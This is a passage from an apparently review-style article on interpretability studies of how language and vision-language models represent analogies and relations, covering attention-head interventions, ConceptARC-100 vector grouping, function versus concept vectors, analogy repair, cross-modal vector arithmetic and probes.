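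A layer that fits one template perfectly scores −0.5 on the other, so part of the fall in one score as the other rises comes from how the scores are calculated. The change in which template fits better still reflects a real change in how the model groups the pictures.

The relational template's lead over the object template grew with the number of objects per picture in most of the open models tested. Noise seemed to shrink the lead. In Gemma-4 E4B, the lead in the late layers fell from 0.24 to 0.15 as the share of relational choices fell from 78% to 69%. The standard error was 0.06, so the drop in the lead could be due to chance.

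### Swapping the output of single attention heads

These similarities don't show that the model uses the relation to choose, so the researchers tested this by intervening on attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's vector.

Researchers ran Gemma-4 26B on the same problem twice, with the relational match as Image A in the first run and Image B in the second. They then repeated the first run, but at the point where the model answers, they replaced one attention head's output with its output from the second run. If the answer moved towards B, the head had been supporting the relational match, and if it moved further towards A, the head had been supporting the object match.

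Most attention heads had almost no effect. The strongest relational head was in layer 28 of 30, and the strongest object head was in layer 12. Swapping the relational head lowered the log-odds of the relational answer by 1.02, which would reduce a 90% probability to about 76%. In five other open models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that two circuits compete, an early one for objects and a late one for relations, and that the stronger one determines the direct answer. The evidence is clearer for the object head than for the relational head. The object head favoured the object match even though the model chose the other option, so it can't simply have been passing on the model's answer. The relational head might have been, because the model answered B in the second run and a head that carried only "the answer is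 B" would have had the same effect. This is a particular concern because the head is so close to the output.

### Written reasoning and the ARC test

The researchers also removed relational heads from Gemma-4 26B by setting their output to zero. The table shows what percentage of the model's 60 answers in each condition were the relational match.

| How Gemma answered | All heads intact | Top relational head removed | Top three removed |
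|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 100 | 86.7 | 50 |
| After written reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the three heads, Gemma's direct answers were at chance, but with written reasoning it still always chose the relational option. Written reasoning must therefore produce the answer without relying on those heads, though the researchers have not identified how. It may work by putting the pattern into words, since the reasoning traces they read first describe the shared pattern and then compare the options with it.

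Minegishi and colleagues then removed three relational heads from Gemma-4 26B and 31B and tested the models on 66 and 80 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, respectively, presented as images. This hurt accuracy more than removing three random heads did. They take this as evidence that the relational circuit also works on puzzles unlike their own.

The evidence for this is weak. Most heads do almost nothing in the matching task, so three random heads are an easy comparison, and any head that helps the model produce answers could matter more than they do. The researchers also scored single cells, because too few whole grids were right to compare the conditions. A solver can get a high cell score without grasping the rule. In the puzzle with the falling cells, a solver that copies the new grid unchanged gets seven of the nine cells right.

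### Operations and concepts in ConceptARC-100

ConceptARC-100, the set of 1,600 new puzzles from Mondorf and colleagues, lets researchers look for relations that many puzzles share. A program builds each puzzle from three parts: a layout for the grid, a selector that determines which objects the rule applies to, and an action that changes them. A puzzle about inside and outside, for example, could combine a layout of a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around it, the selector "objects inside the rectangle", and the action "turn green". Changing the selector to "objects above the reference object" makes it a puzzle about above and below.

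Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model, solved all ten test grids for only 23% of the puzzles. Flawed puzzles probably don't explain this, since the eight language models between them did so for 69%. Qwen did best on finding the centre (83%) and much worse on counting (33%), same or different (36%) and order (40%). The last two require comparing objects with each other, which is close to what an analogy requires.

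The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. The new ones may also be harder, because some of them show a count as stripes drawn over the grid instead of as a separate bar.

To see how Qwen represented the puzzles, the researchers recorded its vector at the end of the third example, by which point the examples had given enough information to infer the rule. They picked a puzzle, a second puzzle with the same action and a third with a different action, and checked whether the second puzzle's vector was closer to the first's than the third's was. If the vectors held no information about actions, it would be closer 50% of the time. They did the same for layouts, selectors and concepts. The table gives the results at layer 39, where the vectors were most clearly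 separated by action.

| Puzzles grouped by | How often the puzzle from the same group was closer (%) |
|---|---|
| Action | 73.4 |
| Concept | 64.5 |
| Layout | 62.5 |
| Selector | 57.7 |

In its early layers, Qwen grouped the puzzles mainly by layout. In later layers, it grouped them by action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles belonged to different concepts. Visual similarity did not fully explain the grouping by action, because the figure for actions fell only to 71.6% when the researchers limited the comparison to puzzles with similar grids.

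Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models form abstractions of operations that hold across many puzzles. Their results support this, but give weaker evidence that models represent relations this way. In a puzzle that turns everything inside a box green, the relation "inside" is in the selector, which had the weakest effect on Qwen's vectors. Qwen still solved 66% of the grids for concepts like this one, so it must have encoded the relation, perhaps in a part of the vector that has little influence on overall similarity.

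The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that Qwen uses this grouping to solve puzzles. One reason for caution is that VARC, the small network they trained from scratch, separated the puzzles by action more clearly (86%) than Qwen did but solved only 18% of the grids.

### Relations that don't drive the answer

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared the attention heads that represent a relation with those that produce the answer in four text-only models, two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5. It tested seven relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and cause and effect. Each relation appeared as an open question in English, an open question in French or Spanish, and a multiple-choice question.

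To find which attention heads carry a relation, researchers compared two kinds of prompts. In "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", the example pairs follow a consistent relation, while in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?" they do not. The researchers copied each head's average output from the intact prompts into the broken ones and measured how much more likely the right answer, "dirty", became. The sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads is called a function vector.

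They then looked for heads whose output was similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads. Their top-20 lists had no heads in common in the larger Llama model and at most four in the others.

To test the vectors' effects, the researchers added them to a prompt that mixed two tasks, finding opposites and translating into French. Without them, the larger Llama model favoured the French translation of "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which continuation was boosted most when the researchers added the "opposite" vector from each format.

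| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French, open question | the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector encodes both the relation and the format, so one taken from multiple-choice questions pushes the model towards producing a bracket. The concept vector encodes the relation with less of the format mixed in, but it works only if the prompt already contains the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that other heads then apply, or may be a backup the model doesn't normally need.

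The models therefore have an abstract representation of "opposite", but their answers come mainly from attention heads that represent the relation in a format-specific way. Because these heads still carry the relation, the finding doesn't imply that the models answer by surface similarity. The dependence on format could help explain why changing the format of an analogy problem often changes a model's score.

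The same technique has been useful with pictures. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extracts one vector for each of several spatial relations from inside a multimodal model. For a relation that none of them covers, it combines the vectors in proportions set by a single example pair, then uses the result to guide the model on a new pair. This carries out an analogy by adding vectors, and the combined vector affects the model's answer, which similarity measurements alone can't show.

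### Repairing a failed analogy

*The Curious Case of Analogies* uses interventions to find where an analogy fails in three older models, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. A typical problem is "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to what?" The researchers kept a problem like this only if the model knew who wrote both books but couldn't name George Orwell without the first pair. This ruled out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers and a simple association with 1984 as the cause of right ones.

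Researchers inserted the vectors into a second prompt that led the model to describe their contents in words. When the model failed on the analogy, the vectors still held information about Jane Austen and the novel *1984*, but the relation "author of" was much harder to find.

For three relations, the researchers replaced the first pair in failed problems with a pair from a problem the model had solved. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, so in those cases the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the first pair. For the remaining errors, they copied the vector for the second term (Jane Austen) into the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy. This corrected 26% to 38% of them, apparently cases where the model had extracted the relation but hadn't transferred it to the new pair.

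Together the two repairs fixed between 50% and 62% of the errors. The 62% figure is generous because it comes from the combination of layers that worked best. Even so, the result is better evidence that the model failed to apply a relation than a low score would be, since the model could solve the problem once the information was in the right place.

### Analogies in the vectors for words and pictures

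Some analogies appear as simple arithmetic on vectors. If the relation between "king" and "queen" is the same as between "man" and "woman", then

queen − king ≈ woman − man

and queen − king + man should land close to woman. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested whether such analogies also hold for pictures. They took 15,455 analogies from an existing set for words and collected about five to ten images for each of the 746 concepts. The average of a concept's image vectors stood for the concept.

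The right concept was among the ten nearest more than 75% of the time in every text model, but less than 45% of the time in every vision model. Ten concepts chosen at random would include the right one about 1.3% of the time, so the better vision models did capture many of these analogies, though far fewer than the text models.

The comparison favours text because the analogies were designed for words. Many link countries with capitals, and a few photographs can't represent "France" as well as the word does. A set of analogies about shape or position might favour the vision models. The models were also separate encoders, so the results don't directly measure what a multimodal language model can do.

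Gideoni and colleagues argue further that no linear map can translate exactly between the two kinds of vector. Suppose a linear map T turned each word vector into the matching picture vector. Since queen − king = woman − man for words,

T(queen) − T(king) = T(woman) − T(man)

so the analogy would have to hold for pictures too, and often it doesn't. The argument is valid in that direction, but the projector in a multimodal language model goes from pictures to words. A map in that direction can create analogies that the picture vectors lack, for example by discarding differences in lighting that had hidden them.

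Their training experiment is better evidence of a practical problem. They trained a version of LLaVA without image-text pairs for certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, although its vision encoder and language model had each already learned them. This version recognised them 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a version trained on all the concepts. The projector, which connects the encoder to the language model, had learned to translate individual concepts more than a general correspondence between images and words.

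They also trained 37 LLaVA models with different vision encoders. Models whose encoders matched the language model more closely did better on four tests of basic failures, such as miscounting the legs of an altered animal. A closer match made almost no difference on Bongard problems. So a poor match between the vision encoder and the language model may explain why models misread images, but there is little evidence that it explains why they miss abstract rules.

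### What a probe finds and what the model can say

A model might also represent an analogy but fail to report it. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Llama 3 models and comparing the probes' results with the models' own answers. One task was to find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". The other was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the true matches rank first.

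| Task | Probe on Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 1B, asked directly | GPT-5.2, asked directly | Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Stories with the same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama encodes the parallel phrases in a sermon but can't use that knowledge when asked. A probe of Llama's activations scored 0.93, while Llama scored 0.18 when asked directly. This gap seems to support their conclusion, but a rule that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. Parallel phrases are usually close together, and the probe could have learned that from activations computed over the whole sermon. For the direct questions, the researchers shuffled the candidates to remove this cue, so the probe and the model didn't have the same information.

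The stories don't have this problem, but they offer no evidence of hidden knowledge either. When asked directly, Llama ranked a true match above a false one 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. If the probe had similar candidates to rank, its score of 0.35 may not be much better than guessing.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it can also succeed through a cue unrelated to the analogy. Huang and colleagues raised the first problem in relation to binding. McGovern and colleagues compared a probe with a simple rule, which helps address the second. Only an intervention, such as swapping or removing an attention head, tests whether the information affects the answer.

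### Models that outsiders can't inspect

Outside researchers can't apply any of these methods to the strongest models, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the developers don't release the weights. Outsiders see only the models' answers and whatever reasoning the companies choose to show. The developers could run the tests themselves.

Minegishi and colleagues found late relational heads in several families of open models, so closed models may well have them too. But commercial models often reason in writing before they answer, and Gemma didn't need its relational heads when it did so. Even a complete account of how an open model answers directly might therefore explain little about how a commercial model solves an analogy in normal use.

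Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that when a closed model always chooses the relational match, their test can't distinguish real abstraction from a simpler strategy. The counting version of the test was more informative because GPT-5.4 chose the object match in 17.5% of cases, but it doesn't show whether the model miscounted the objects or preferred the familiar ones.
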